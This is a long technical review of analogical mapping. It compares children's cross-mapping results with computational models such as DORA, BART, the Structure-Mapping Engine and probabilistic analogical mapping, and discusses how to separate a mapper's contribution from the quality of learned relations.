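In a larger study, *Bias and sensitivity to task constraints in spontaneous relational attention*, Murphy, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested 117 American and 172 Chinese children aged four to eleven. The researchers pointed to an object in one scene and asked only what "goes with" it in the other. The other scene contained a lookalike in the first and third blocks of items but not in the second.

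| Answer | First block | Second block, no lookalike | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, same role | 26% | 44% | 32% |
| United States, lookalike | 44% | None available | 38% |
| China, same role | 21% | 53% | 25% |
| China, lookalike | 67% | None available | 63% |

The Chinese children chose lookalikes more often than the Americans, yet they also gave more relational answers when there were no lookalikes. Missing knowledge of the relations does not easily explain this pattern. Many of the children could match by role but preferred not to. The comparison between countries needs some caution because the Americans were museum visitors, while the Chinese children came from kindergartens and primary schools. The instructions were also in different languages, although the researchers checked the translation.

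Only the ten- and eleven-year-olds gave noticeably more relational answers in the third block than in the first. The increase was 23 percentage points in China and 16 in the United States, where it was not quite statistically significant. These children seem to have worked out from the second block what the researchers wanted. One child in a pilot study said, "Oh, I just realized I was doing it wrong before".

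### Comparing people with machines

That child had learned to interpret the question differently, without learning a new relation. A machine's feature matches may also result from how it interprets the question. In the Hong Kong and American study, the experimenter said, "Look, here is a boy reaching for a cookie", and then asked what was like the boy in the bottom picture. The other boy is a sensible answer to that question. The children had two practice items with feedback, in which the experimenter stressed that the answer should have the same part in the pattern. A language model that receives only the question, without this guidance, has a harder task.

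Small changes in the question can also affect how adults respond. Ichien (2023), in *Relations in Human Cognition*, found that adults tend to use relations when they judge how similar two things are, but not when they judge how different they are. The errors of a mapper that receives only two representations can't come from misreading a question, because its designers have already decided what counts as a correspondence. Comparing it with people is therefore fair only if the people know what the task is.

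The makeup of the human sample also affects comparisons with models. Richland, Chan and colleagues excluded nine children for failing to grasp the task, based partly on their scores on the simplest items, so the reported averages describe children who could already do some of those items. A researcher who includes every run of a model, even runs where it misinterpreted the format, is comparing the model with a selected group of people.

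There is also no single human score to use as the target. Adults averaged 87% on the sticker task, which gave them feedback, but mostly chose the lookalike in Markman and Gentner's pictures when they hadn't rated the pairs first. A model that scores 87% with sparse objects has matched the adult average on the sticker task. If a model follows appearance under a vague instruction, it may be doing what most adults would do. To find out whether it can match by role at all, researchers would have to state the rule and test it again, with and without the lookalikes.

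## Obtaining learned relations that can be mapped

A mapper needs a description of each situation before it can match anything. Suppose a researcher writes CHASES(cat 1, mouse 1) for one scene and CHASES(mouse 2, cat 2) for the other. Both descriptions use the same relation, and the order of the arguments gives the roles, so a mapper that obeys parallel connectivity has to pair cat 1 with mouse 2. Passing this test shows that the mapper follows its rules, but the researcher supplied the roles and bindings. A test of a learned representation has to use relations that the system learned.

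### The dispute over hand-written input

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) had a broader objection to hand-written input. They argued that programs such as the Structure-Mapping Engine leave out high-level perception, the process that turns a raw situation into a description in terms of concepts. For example, anyone who lists ATTRACTS, MORE-MASSIVE-THAN and REVOLVES-AROUND for both the solar system and the atom, and omits nearly everything else, has already noticed most of the analogy.

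One defence is that a separate module could supply the descriptions ready-made. Chalmers and colleagues rejected this because they thought perception could not be separated from other thinking, even in principle. In their model, perception and mapping worked together, so the program built up a representation that suited the context. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) presents their proposal as two additions to the usual list of steps in analogy: building representations dynamically, and letting the steps run in parallel and affect one another.

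Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception*, defended the separation. They regarded mapping as domain-general (the same process works on any subject matter) and thought it useful to distinguish it from steps such as retrieving a similar situation from memory. The critics' programs also had hand-written parts, called codelets, which are small pieces of code that each do a little of the work. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of Hofstadter's book of the same name, raised the potential criticism that a program's designer writes its codelets in advance.

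Keeping representation separate from mapping is useful for testing, because if a program could revise its representation while mapping, a correct answer might depend more on the revisions than on what the system had learned beforehand. A test of representations can keep them separate without settling whether people perceive and map at the same time. The complaint about hand-written input still applies, though. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2022), in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*, use "tailorability" for the danger that modellers will assume whatever features, identical relations or higher-order propositions suit their favourite matching algorithm.

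Training a network directly on analogy problems avoids hand-written input altogether. Lu and colleagues describe networks that learned to solve visual puzzles from very large data sets, one with 1.42 million problems. But these networks choose an answer directly from their internal codes, with no separate step for comparing two situations. They don't provide relations that a researcher could extract and give to a mapper. DORA and BART, a model of word meanings, do provide such relations, in quite different ways.

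### How DORA learns a role

DORA starts with objects described by flat lists of features, in which nothing marks a feature as a role or connects it to another object. In the 2022 simulations, a simple visual preprocessor made these lists from images. It found edges by their contrast, treated any closed outline as one object, and recorded the object's position and size, and its colour in colour images. Larger values activated more feature units, so an object 109 pixels wide would have 109 features for its width, plus one identifying the dimension as width. The researchers also gave the objects random extra features as noise.

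In 2008, Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer, in *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts*, explained the learning process with a child who compares a truck to an elephant. The truck and the elephant each activate their own features. Both activate "big", which therefore receives about twice as much input as "has wheels" or "has a trunk" and becomes about twice as active. DORA then recruits a new unit and connects it to the active features by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The 2022 version uses a rule of the form

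Δw = γ·r·(a − w)

where w is the strength of the connection, r the activity of the new unit, a the activity of the feature, and γ the learning rate. DORA holds r at 1 while the new unit learns, so each connection moves towards the activity of its feature. Because DORA also divides every feature's activity by the largest input to any feature, the connection to "big" approaches 1 and the connections to unshared features approach about 0.5.

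One comparison is therefore not enough to isolate a property. Repeated comparisons help because DORA can compare what it has already learned. Suppose two learned units each have a connection of 1 to "big" and connections of 0.5 to various features that the other lacks. When both units are fully active, "big" receives an input of 2 and each unshared feature receives 0.5. After the division, their activities are 1 and 0.25, so the next unit will represent "big" more purely.

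Features that the examples share by accident are harder to remove. If the truck and the elephant are both moving, the first version of "big" will include "in motion", and DORA will need a comparison with something big but stationary to weaken that connection. Doumas and colleagues cite evidence that children's early ideas of relations also include properties of the particular objects involved.

A model can learn predicates by comparing objects only if it represents objects and roles with the same features. Many earlier models used separate features for the two so that relations would match only relations and objects only objects. In such a model, "red" as a property of a ball would share no features with "red" as a predicate, so comparing red objects could never produce the predicate.

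### How the network produces "more", "less" and "same"

A ball is "higher" only in relation to something else. The 2008 simulations mostly avoided this difficulty by using objects whose feature lists already included hand-coded relational features such as "more" and "less". This left part of the critics' complaint unanswered, since the network learned to isolate and bind relational features it had been given. The 2022 version has a circuit that produces these features from absolute magnitudes.

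Suppose a ball is 60 pixels above the bottom of the screen and a paddle is 10 pixels above it. If a and b are the lists of active units for the two heights, with 1 for each active unit, then

E = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = 60 − 10 = 50

A positive difference means "more", a negative one "less" and zero "same". The circuit gets this result by competition, without doing the subtraction:

1. The units for the two objects inhibit each other. The ball's unit receives more input, so it wins and becomes active first.
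2. A part of the circuit that responds to early firing activates a set of features, and the ball's unit forms connections to them. These features now represent "more".
3. An inhibitor silences the ball's unit, which lets the paddle's unit become active. A part of the circuit that responds to later firing connects the paddle to the features for "less".
4. If the heights had been equal, both units would have been active together, and the circuit would have connected them to the features for "same".

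The connections from the circuit to these features start out random, so the features that come to represent "more" are arbitrary. After training, the circuit activates the same features each time. It responds to width or size in the same way as to height, because its response depends only on which object's unit has more input.

At this stage the ball has the features "more" and "height", but it still has all its other features, including its exact height of 60 pixels. DORA then compares it with something else that is higher than its neighbour, perhaps a paddle on another screen. "More" and "height" are among the features they share, and the Hebbian learning described above gradually turns these two into a separate unit for the role "higher". If DORA compares "wider" with "taller", the same process produces a general "greater than".

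### From two roles to one relation

Once DORA has roles, it can link them. Suppose a bird is high and a cat is low in one scene, while a clock is high and a ball is low in another. DORA maps the bird to the clock and the cat to the ball, and the two role-filler pairs in one scene fire in sync with those in the other. This pattern causes DORA to recruit another unit, which learns connections to both pairs. The result is a two-place relation, higher-than(bird, cat).

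The finished network has four layers. From bottom to top, they contain features, units for individual roles and objects, units for role-filler pairs, and units for whole propositions. Researchers can tell which role a unit represents by looking at the features it connects to. DORA doesn't use names such as "higher", which are only for the reader's convenience.

DORA represents roles and their fillers with the same pool of features, so it binds them by firing the role first and then the filler. In its predecessor, LISA, a role fires at the same moment as its filler. If DORA did this, the features of "higher" and the features of the ball would be active together, and nothing would indicate which belonged to the role. Inhibitors attached to the units keep the sequence going and make the units for single roles and objects alternate twice as fast as the units for role-filler pairs.

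The sequence can also keep several propositions separate. If A stands for larger+Fido, B for smaller+Sara, C for larger+Bill and D for smaller+Mary, then firing in the order ABABABCDCDCD means that Fido is bigger than Sara and Bill is bigger than Mary. The order ADADADCBCBCB uses the same four pairs but means that Fido is bigger than Mary and Bill is bigger than Sara.

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, argue that linking roles to each other is a separate ability from binding them to objects. An animal that reaches for objects can use hand-distance(glass), which takes one argument, instead of the relation distance(glass, hand), because the hand never changes. The relation can-fit-inside(x, y) can't be reduced this way because both objects can vary. Someone extracting relations from a trained system should therefore check both that the roles exist and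 that they are linked.

### What DORA learned and how to measure it

In the 2022 simulations, Doumas and colleagues trained DORA without feedback on four sets of images:

| Material | Amount | Learning trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 150 scenes of two to five objects, with five dimensions | 3,000 |
| Simple shapes with added data | 150 scenes, with 50 dimensions and far more noise | 10,000 |
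| Screens from Breakout, a video game about hitting a ball with a paddle | 250 games of random moves | 2,500 |
| Pictures of several objects from CLEVR, a data set for visual reasoning | 300 images | 2,500 |

For the shapes, they calculated how selectively each unit represented a single role. They listed 15 possible roles by combining "more", "less" and "same" with horizontal position, vertical position, width, height and size. The relational selectivity of a unit is

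Q = (mean connection to the features of its best role) / (1 + mean connection to all other features)

where the "best role" is the one on the list with the highest mean connection. A unit with connections of 1 to "more" and "height" and 0 to everything else scores 1. If its other connections averaged 0.5, it would score 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A unit that responded to "height" but to none of "more", "less" and "same" would score 0.5, since it has half of what each role for height requires.

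After 3,000 trials, mean selectivity was just below 0.7 with both five and 50 dimensions, and it kept rising in the longer simulation. This average probably understates the quality of the roles DORA uses, because DORA never deletes its early, rough versions but becomes less likely to retrieve them as better ones accumulate.

A unit can also score high despite a fault that matters for cross-mappings. The formula, if read literally, averages over every other feature in the pool. With 1,000 such features, a unit with full connections to "more", "height" and "round" would score 1/1.001, or about 0.999, even though the role would match round objects better than square ones. Reporting the strongest irrelevant connection alongside Q would be safer.

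Since Q doesn't measure linking, the researchers also counted complete relations. With the simple shapes, DORA mostly learned single roles for about the first 300 trials. By the 1,000th trial, it had learned all 15 relations that the list allowed, such as above, wider and same-size. Learning 50 dimensions took about ten times as long as learning five.

DORA used its relations to learn Breakout, in which the paddle moves left and right. It then played well from the first game of Pong, in which the paddle moves up and down. Four comparison networks showed no transfer, even though three of them had the same preprocessed input. DORA also failed to transfer when the researchers disrupted the timing of its firing after it had learned Breakout.

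### Relation vectors from word embeddings

BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations) starts with words instead of pictures. Its input for each word is an embedding, a list of 300 numbers. Lu and colleagues used embeddings that a program called Word2vec had learned from a large body of Google News articles. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

The simplest way to represent a relation between two words is to subtract one embedding from the other. The vector from love to hate is hate − love, and a researcher can compare its direction with that of cold − hot. Lu and colleagues use this method as a baseline. It has had some success with concepts that are close in meaning but is unreliable with less similar ones. It would also fail on the cat and the mouse, because swapping the animals reverses the vector even though the relation is the same. Costello made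 much the same argument in the dispute over relational priming.

BART instead learns from labelled examples, typically about 20 pairs of words that have a relation and 70 that don't. Lu and colleagues trained it on 135 relations, including category and member (fruit : apple), part and whole (finger : hand) and contrast (hot : cold). It processes each pair of words in three stages:

1. It joins the two embeddings into a list of 600 numbers, then adds a second copy sorted by how much the two words differ on each feature. Love and hate differ in features related to emotion, and rich and poor in features related to wealth. Sorting moves these features to similar positions, so that BART can detect what the two contrasts have in common.
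2. It selects the features that best predict the relation.
3. It estimates how much weight each selected feature should have.

For a new pair of words, x and y, BART calculates the probability of every relation it knows:

Rel(x, y) = [P(R₁ | x, y), P(R₂ | x, y), …, P(R₂₇₀ | x, y)]

BART has 270 relations because it also forms the converse of each one it learns, for example turning "category and member" into "member and category". Lu and colleagues raise each probability to the fifth power, which reduces 0.9 to 0.59 but 0.5 to only 0.03, so the most likely relations dominate. They then append another 270 numbers, each the probability that x fills the first role of one of the relations. This gives each ordered pair a vector of 540 numbers, which they use as input to a procedure called probabilistic analogical mapping.

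BART learns whole relations before it learns their roles, whereas DORA learns the roles first. Lu and colleagues support BART's order by citing an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues, in which people who had learned that "to cake" means to make a cake could work out what a "caker" is. The experiment shows that people can derive a role from a relation they know, but not that they learn their first relations before their roles.

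### What each method presupposes

Both methods reduce hand-written input without eliminating it. DORA needs a person or a preprocessor to separate the objects first, as Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*. Treating every closed outline as an object works well for a ball and a paddle on a plain background, but it would probably not work for a photograph of a cat partly hidden behind a fence. If the preprocessor merged the cat with the mouse, DORA would have no separate fillers to bind.

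DORA's circuit also requires magnitude codes in which a larger value produces more activity. If another network's learned representation lacks this property, a researcher would have to convert it before DORA could use it. And because the circuit will label any two properties as "more" and "less", even if they aren't on a scale, someone must restrict it to real magnitudes. In the video games, the researchers also chose which learned relations DORA would use to describe the screen.

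In these simulations, DORA learned only relations of magnitude or sameness, not "chases". Doumas and colleagues argue that it could learn chasing from features that stay constant across examples, such as one object's continued movement towards another, but they admit that finding such features is the hard part.

BART needs embeddings, labelled examples of relations and a list of concept pairs. The list matters most for cross-mappings, because a relation vector depends only on the two words and their order. BART gives cat : mouse the same vector whichever animal is chasing. Lu and colleagues treat verbs as concepts too, so they can represent "hammer hits nail" with the pairs hammer : hit, hit : nail and hammer : nail. In the same way, the two chases become

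- cat : chase, chase : mouse, cat : mouse
- mouse : chase, chase : cat, mouse : cat

These lists differ only because a person or a language-processing program put the chaser before the verb and the animal being chased after it. If a researcher gave BART every ordered pair of the three words, it would produce the same six vectors for both scenes, and no mapper could distinguish the scenes. If a mapper succeeds with the two lists above, it relies on BART's vectors for the similarity between cat : chase and mouse : chase, but on whoever made the lists for the bindings.

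## Choosing the procedure that finds the correspondences

Suppose a system has learned the relation "chases", and someone has recorded which animal fills which role. The mapper, the procedure that finds the correspondences, still has to match each animal to one in a second scene, either by role or by features. Some mappers ignore the animals' features, while others weigh them against the relation. The same representation can therefore pass a cross-mapping test with one mapper and fail it with another.

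### How much weight the relation needs

A small calculation shows how this happens. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. Suppose a mapper gives each possible mapping the score

score = (1 − α) × object similarity + α × relation similarity

where α is the weight on relations, between 0 and 1. Two identical objects have a similarity of 1, and two different objects have a similarity of 0.2. The feature match pairs cat with cat and mouse with mouse, so its object similarity is 1 + 1 = 2. The relational match pairs each cat with a mouse, so its object similarity is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. On objects alone, the feature match leads by 1.6.

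Now suppose the relational match has a relation similarity of 1 and the feature match has 0. The relational match wins when

α × 1 > (1 − α) × 1.6

which means that α must exceed 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62.

A learned code might represent "cat chases mouse" and "mouse chases cat" similarly. The relational match might then score 1 on the relation and the feature match 0.8. With a lead of only 0.2 for the relational match, α must exceed 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. In general, if the feature match leads by d on objects and the relational match leads by r on the relation, the threshold is d/(d + r).

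| Relational match's lead on the relation | Threshold when different objects score 0.2 | Threshold when different objects score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0 | None | None |

A mapper with α = 1 ignores the objects completely, so it passes even if the code separates the two directions by only 0.01. This shows that the code contains some information about direction, but not whether that information could outweigh a strong resemblance between objects. The threshold α is more informative than a pass at a fixed α. For example, a mapper set to 0.95 would pass with both the code that needs 0.62 and the code that needs 0.89, although the first can withstand much more influence from lookalikes.

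The last column shows why thresholds have to be compared using the same objects. A poor relation code needs a weight of 0.67 when the objects all look rather alike, which is close to what a perfect code needs when the objects are more distinctive.

### Merging local matches into a global one

The Structure-Mapping Engine starts with small matches and combines them. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate its constraints with an analogy in which Fido chases Fluffy in one event and Fluffy chases Squeaky in the other. This is a cross-mapping because Fluffy is the quarry in the first event and the chaser in the second. Matching the two chases pairs Fido with Fluffy, and Fluffy with Squeaky. Matching Fluffy to herself as well would break one-to-one correspondence, even though she is the same object in both events.

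This step doesn't use the objects' features. They can only affect the answer earlier, when the program decides which matches to build on.

To see how, add the attributes CAT and MOUSE to the two chases. The program then works in three stages:

1. It proposes every match between identical predicates, without checking whether the proposals are compatible. The CHASES match suggests pairing cat 1 with mouse 2 and mouse 1 with cat 2. The CAT match suggests pairing the two cats, and the MOUSE match the two mice.
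2. It groups the proposals into clusters, called kernels, that are each consistent, and gives each kernel a score. A match passes some of its score down to the matches between its arguments, so proposals that belong to a deep structure score more.
3. It takes the kernel with the highest score and adds any others that are compatible with it. The CHASES kernel isn't compatible with either of the other two, because each animal would then have two partners.

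If the CHASES kernel scores highest, the program builds the relational match first. But each additional attribute the two cats share slightly raises the score of the feature match, which is why objects with many attributes could lead the program to select the feature match instead in simulations of the sticker task.

The original program that Falkenhainer and colleagues described could run with one set of rules for analogy and another for overall similarity. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the current version always looks for matches at every level, including attributes. Forbus and colleagues still expect relational matches to be chosen in most cases because the program favours connected structure.

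A test with this program therefore depends on what the researcher includes in the description. If it contains CHASES(cat 1, mouse 1) but not CAT(cat 1), the program passes with no feature match to compete with the relational one. The name "cat 1" doesn't help because the program doesn't compare the names of objects. For a real cross-mapping, the description has to include the features as attributes.

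The program can return up to three mappings, and by default it drops any that score less than 80% of the best one. A researcher can use this cutoff to check whether the relational match scored well above the feature match. If the feature match also appears in the output, it scored at least 80% as high. The program also accepts match filters, which let a larger system require or forbid certain correspondences. Filters are useful in complex tasks, but one that required cat 1 to match mouse 2 would supply the answer.

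The program is easy to obtain, since the Qualitative Reasoning Group's *Structure-Mapping Engine, Version 4* supplies the source code, instructions and examples. Preparing a learned representation for it is harder. The standard version needs symbols, but most networks encode relations as lists of numbers, so someone has to decide when two of these codes count as the same relation. If the similarity cut-off is 0.7, two codes with a similarity of 0.71 become identical symbols, just as two with a similarity of 0.99 do, and the difference between a barely adequate code and a very good one is lost before the mapping starts. Gentner and Forbus mention versions of the program that incorporate numerical codes, which could avoid some of this loss.

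### A network trained to produce the same mappings

Crouse and colleagues wanted to know how far a network could learn the rules of structure mapping instead of having them built in. Their Analogical Matching Network still receives symbolic descriptions, which it converts into two graphs. In the first, all objects share one generic label, and each predicate has a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. This graph shows which parts of the two descriptions have the same structure. In the second, each object has its own identifier, which shows whether two propositions concern the same object.

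The network lists the pairs of elements whose structures are almost identical, then selects correspondences from the list one at a time until it selects a stop signal. Each choice depends on how well a candidate fits the correspondences already selected. The network learned from 100,000 artificial examples to follow one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity most of the time, although nothing forces it to follow either.

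Because all objects have the same label, their names can't bias the network toward matching a cat with a cat. In this, the network resembles a mapper with α = 1. Features can still affect the mapping if a researcher encodes them as predicates, as in CAT(cat 1) and CAT(cat 2), because the network keeps predicates. The shared attribute then supports the feature match, much as it does in the Structure-Mapping Engine.

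Crouse and colleagues compared the network with that program on material from earlier research. The random labels made the network's answers vary, so the researchers ran each problem 16 times and kept the mapping that agreed best with the others.

| Material | Comparisons | Average structural score relative to the program's | Mappings without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out among shapes | 3,405 | 96% | 56% |
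| Moral dilemmas | 420 | 96% | 33% |
| Geometric analogies | 866 | 104% | 79% |

The structural scores that make the network look like a close substitute leave out the invalid correspondences. For the moral dilemmas, two thirds of the mappings contained at least one error. For the odd-one-out problems, about 13% of the correspondences were not one-to-one and 14% violated parallel connectivity.

These errors are a serious drawback for testing representations. In a cross-mapping, an error in parallel connectivity can pair the chaser with the quarry, which looks exactly like a binding failure in the representation. The network was tested on descriptions much larger than one chase, so it may do better on a small cross-mapping, but a researcher would have to check that with hand-written relations first.

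### Mapping by firing together

DORA holds one situation in its focus of attention and the other in active memory. Instead of listing possible mappings and choosing between them, it learns a connection between two units when they are active at the same time. Doumas and colleagues illustrate this with taller(square, circle) in the focus and taller(circle, square) in memory. The two squares are identical, and so are the two circles. The correct mapping pairs the square in the focus with the circle in memory, since each is the taller object.

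The focus contains two role-filler pairs, more-height+square and less-height+circle. One firing cycle goes as follows:

1. The unit for more-height+square becomes active. Because DORA fires a role before its filler, the unit for "more-height" fires first.
2. This activates the features "more" and "height", which both situations share. They activate "more-height" in memory, and with it the pair to which that role belongs, more-height+circle.
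3. An inhibitor silences "more-height" in the focus. In the brief gap before the next unit fires, another inhibitor clears the roles and objects in memory, but not the pairs. The unit for more-height+circle stays active.
4. The square in the focus fires. In memory, the active pair supports the circle, so the square and the circle are active together and DORA begins to connect them.
5. The second pair in the focus, less-height+circle, goes through the same steps. "Less-height" activates less-height+square in memory, and the circle in the focus becomes connected to the square.

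Step 4 contains the conflict between features and roles, because the firing square also activates all the features of the other square. The equations in Doumas and colleagues' supplement show why the lookalike loses. An object in memory receives an input from its features of

Σ(activity of each feature × its connection) / (1 + number of features)

Suppose a square has ten features, all fully active and with connections of 1. The square in memory then receives 10/11, or about 0.91. But every object also receives an inhibition of 1 from a fully active pair to which it doesn't belong, which leaves the square with −0.09. After the first round of firing, the circle receives an excitation of 1 from its own pair. Even if it shares no features with the square, it leads by 1.09. (This leaves out the competition between the objects, which would increase the lead.)

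Making the objects richer hardly changes this result. With 100 features instead of ten, the input to the lookalike would rise from 0.91 to 0.99. Dividing by the number of features keeps this input below 1, so it can't cancel the inhibition from the active pair. With these settings, DORA should not show the large difference between rich and sparse objects that three-year-olds showed in the sticker task. Weakening the inhibition would give the lookalike a better chance, and simulations with DORA's predecessor LISA used weaker inhibition to reproduce children's errors.

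DORA strengthens the emerging mapping as it goes. For each pair of units, it accumulates the product of their activities, and from these totals it learns mapping connections. An active unit in the focus then sends each unit of the same type in memory an input of

activity × (3w − largest mapping connection of one unit − largest mapping connection of the other)

where w is the connection between the two units. Suppose the square in the focus has a connection of 1 to the circle in memory, and the circle in the focus has a connection of 1 to the square in memory. When the square in the focus fires, the circle in memory receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The square in memory receives 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. This pushes the network towards one-to-one correspondence without an absolute rule.

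The quality of the learned relation matters mostly in step 2, where DORA has to select the correct role. Suppose the roles are perfectly clean, with "more-height" connected only to "more" and "height", and "less-height" only to "less" and "height". When "more-height" fires, its counterpart in memory receives an input of 2/3, and the "less-height" role in memory receives 1/3. If DORA had learned only "height" for both roles, they would receive the same input, and it would have no way to tell which pair is right.

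Between these extremes, competition between the units can turn a small advantage into a complete win. This makes DORA good at solving cross-mappings but limits what its answer reveals about the relation it started with. A role that wins by 0.05 may lead to the same mapping as one that wins by 0.33.

DORA also treats the two situations differently, because the one in the focus controls the firing. Running each item in both directions would show whether the answer depends on which situation comes first.

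### Weighing concepts against relations

Probabilistic analogical mapping lets a researcher set the balance between features and relations directly. Lu and colleagues represent each situation as a graph, in which the nodes are concepts and the edges are relations between them. In their main version, each node has a Word2vec embedding and each edge has a relation vector from BART. The mapper then looks for the correspondences that maximise

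Σ mᵢᵢ′ · mⱼⱼ′ · S(relation ij, relation i′j′) + λ · Σ mᵢᵢ′ · S(concept i, concept i′)

Here i and j are concepts in the first situation, i′ and j′ are concepts in the second, mᵢᵢ′ is the probability that i corresponds to i′, and S is similarity. The first sum rewards a mapping for pairing similar relations, and the second for pairing similar concepts. (Lu and colleagues write λ as α, but it is the weight on objects, the opposite of α in the illustration above.)

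The mapper starts by giving every correspondence the same probability. It then repeats three operations:

1. It calculates the support for each correspondence from the similarity of the two concepts and from the relations that would match if their neighbours also corresponded.
2. It increases the probability of correspondences with more support.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that those for each concept add up to 1, in both situations.

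With each repetition, the mapper exaggerates the differences in support a little more, until nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Lu and colleagues used 500 repetitions. The mapper arrives at a one-to-one correspondence gradually, without trying every possible mapping (3.6 million for ten concepts on each side).

With the similarities from the earlier illustration, the relational match scores 1 + 0.4λ and the feature match scores 2λ, so the relational match scores higher when λ is below 0.625. This is the same threshold as before, because a λ of 0.625 puts 1/1.625, or about 62%, of the weight on relations.

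Lu and colleagues used λ to simulate Gentner and Toupin's experiment with toy animals. They set it to 2 for the younger children and 1 for the older ones, changed nothing else, and reproduced the main trends in the children's results. Both simulated groups had the same concepts and relations, so the difference between them came entirely from the mapper. A researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that the younger group's representation of relations was worse.

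The simulation doesn't show that real children differ in this way. It also doesn't test whether the relation vectors could supply the bindings, because it took the bindings from the word order of the sentences.

### Comparing whole situations as vectors

It would be cheaper to compare two situations without working out any correspondences. Plate (1993), in *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, encoded a whole event as a single list of numbers. "Spot bit Jane" becomes

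bite + (biter ⊛ Spot) + (bitten ⊛ Jane)

scaled to a standard length. The symbol ⊛ stands for circular convolution, which combines two lists of n numbers, x and y, into a third list of the same length:

zⱼ = Σ xₖ · yⱼ₋ₖ

The subscripts wrap round, so position −1 is the last position in the list. The combined list for biter ⊛ Spot resembles the one for biter ⊛ Fido if Spot and Fido have similar codes, but it doesn't resemble "biter" or "Spot". Plate could therefore store the bindings in a list of fixed length and compare two events with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results.

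Plate compared several events with "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot". Spot, Fido and Rover are dogs; Jane, John and Fred are people; Felix is a cat and Mort is a mouse. Each value in the table is an average over 100 runs with lists of 2,048 numbers.

| Event | Kind of comparison | Ordinary vectors | Vectors with role context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fido bit John, causing John to flee from Fido | Literal similarity | 0.70 | 0.81 |
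| Fred bit Rover, causing Rover to flee from Fred | Cross-mapped analogy | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Felix bit Mort, causing Mort to flee from Felix | Ordinary analogy | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| John fled from Fido, causing Fido to bite John | Surface similarity | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mort bit Felix, causing Mort to flee from Felix | False analogy | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With ordinary vectors, the cross-mapped analogy scored higher than the ordinary one, 0.47 against 0.39. Both events have the right structure, but the cross-mapped one also contains a dog and a person. Their resemblance to Spot and Jane raises the score, although matching them by resemblance gives the wrong correspondences. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the method handled the cross-mapping well. The surface-similarity event also scored 0.47, even though its causes and effects are reversed. Without familiar objects, the ordinary vectors couldn't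 distinguish a true analogy from a false one.

Plate improved the results by adding an object's other role to its code. For example, the code for Spot as the one Jane fled from also included "something that bites". When both events included this added information, the two analogies scored higher than the surface similarity and the false analogy in all 100 runs. When only the stored events included it, the ranking hardly changed.

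Adding context makes an object's role one of its features, so it has the same weakness as role features elsewhere. In Plate's example, two dogs each bite a different boy. The vectors can't show whether each boy fled from the dog that bit him or from the other dog, because each boy has been bitten and has fled in both cases.

A similarity score of 0.69, or even a perfect score, doesn't indicate whether Spot corresponds to Fred or to Rover. Plate intended the method as a quick first search of memory, before a slower procedure finds the correspondences. A researcher could build such a procedure from the same vectors, since an approximate inverse of convolution recovers the object bound to a role. Recovering the biter from each event would give Spot and Fred. But this procedure would be another mapper with α = 1, because it would pair objects only by role and ignore that Spot and Rover are both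 dogs.

Vectors can also transform one situation into another. Emruli and Sandin (2013), in *Analogical Mapping with Sparse Distributed Memory*, combined the binary code for "the circle is above the square" with the code for "the square is below the circle" to make a mapping vector that turns the first description into the second. After learning three such examples, their model could apply the change to new shapes. The model produces a new description instead of a list of correspondences, so a researcher would still have to decode that description to find what each object was mapped to.

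### Separating the mapper from the representation

A researcher can tell whether a pass is due to the mapper or the representation only by changing one at a time. To compare two representations, the researcher has to keep the mapper fixed, including its weights, cut-offs and any rescaling of the similarities. To find out how much the mapper contributes, the researcher keeps the representation fixed and changes the mapper.

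Lu and colleagues compared two procedures for mapping with BART's relation vectors. They gave people and models two sets of three words, such as weapon, gun, rifle and mammal, dog, beagle, with one set in a scrambled order. On problems with categories like these, probabilistic mapping got all three words right 83% of the time. A procedure that tried every order and chose the one with the most similar relations scored 69%, and people scored 74%. Both procedures used the same relation vectors, so the difference of 14 percentage points can't be due to what BART had learned.

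Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the mappers treat uninformative relations. Their mapper gives more influence to a relation that resembles only a few relations in the other situation, whereas the exhaustive procedure counts all relations equally. Their mapper also gave the concepts a small weight, with λ set to 0.1. They chose this value by searching for the one with the highest accuracy on this task, so the 83% is weaker evidence of how well the relation vectors work alone.

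They also kept the mapper and changed its input. One set of materials contained 20 scientific analogies and metaphors, such as the solar system and the atom, each reduced to a few keywords. Another compared a general who sends small groups of soldiers along several roads to capture a fortress with a doctor who uses rays to destroy a tumour.

| Input to the same mapper | Keywords mapped correctly in 20 analogies | Main correspondences found between general and doctor, out of seven |
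|---|---|---|
| Concepts and BART relations | 85% | 7 |
| Concepts and differences between embeddings | 77% | 2 |
| Concepts only | 77% | 4 |
| BART relations only | Not reported here | 3 |

BART's relations clearly improved the mappings. The differences between embeddings did not raise the average for the 20 analogies, and in the story the mapper did worse with them than with no relations. But the concepts alone were enough to map 77% of the keywords. These materials are not cross-mappings, so the correct match is often the one that resembles the original, and a high score is relatively weak evidence about the relations.

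Combining this design with a cross-mapping would reveal more. Suppose two learned representations describe the same scenes with the same objects, and a researcher gradually raises α, the weight on relations. If one representation starts to give the relational match at 0.62 and the other at 0.89, the first separates the roles more strongly. Testing only at α = 1 or only at α = 0.5 would miss this difference, because both representations would pass at 1 and fail at 0.5.

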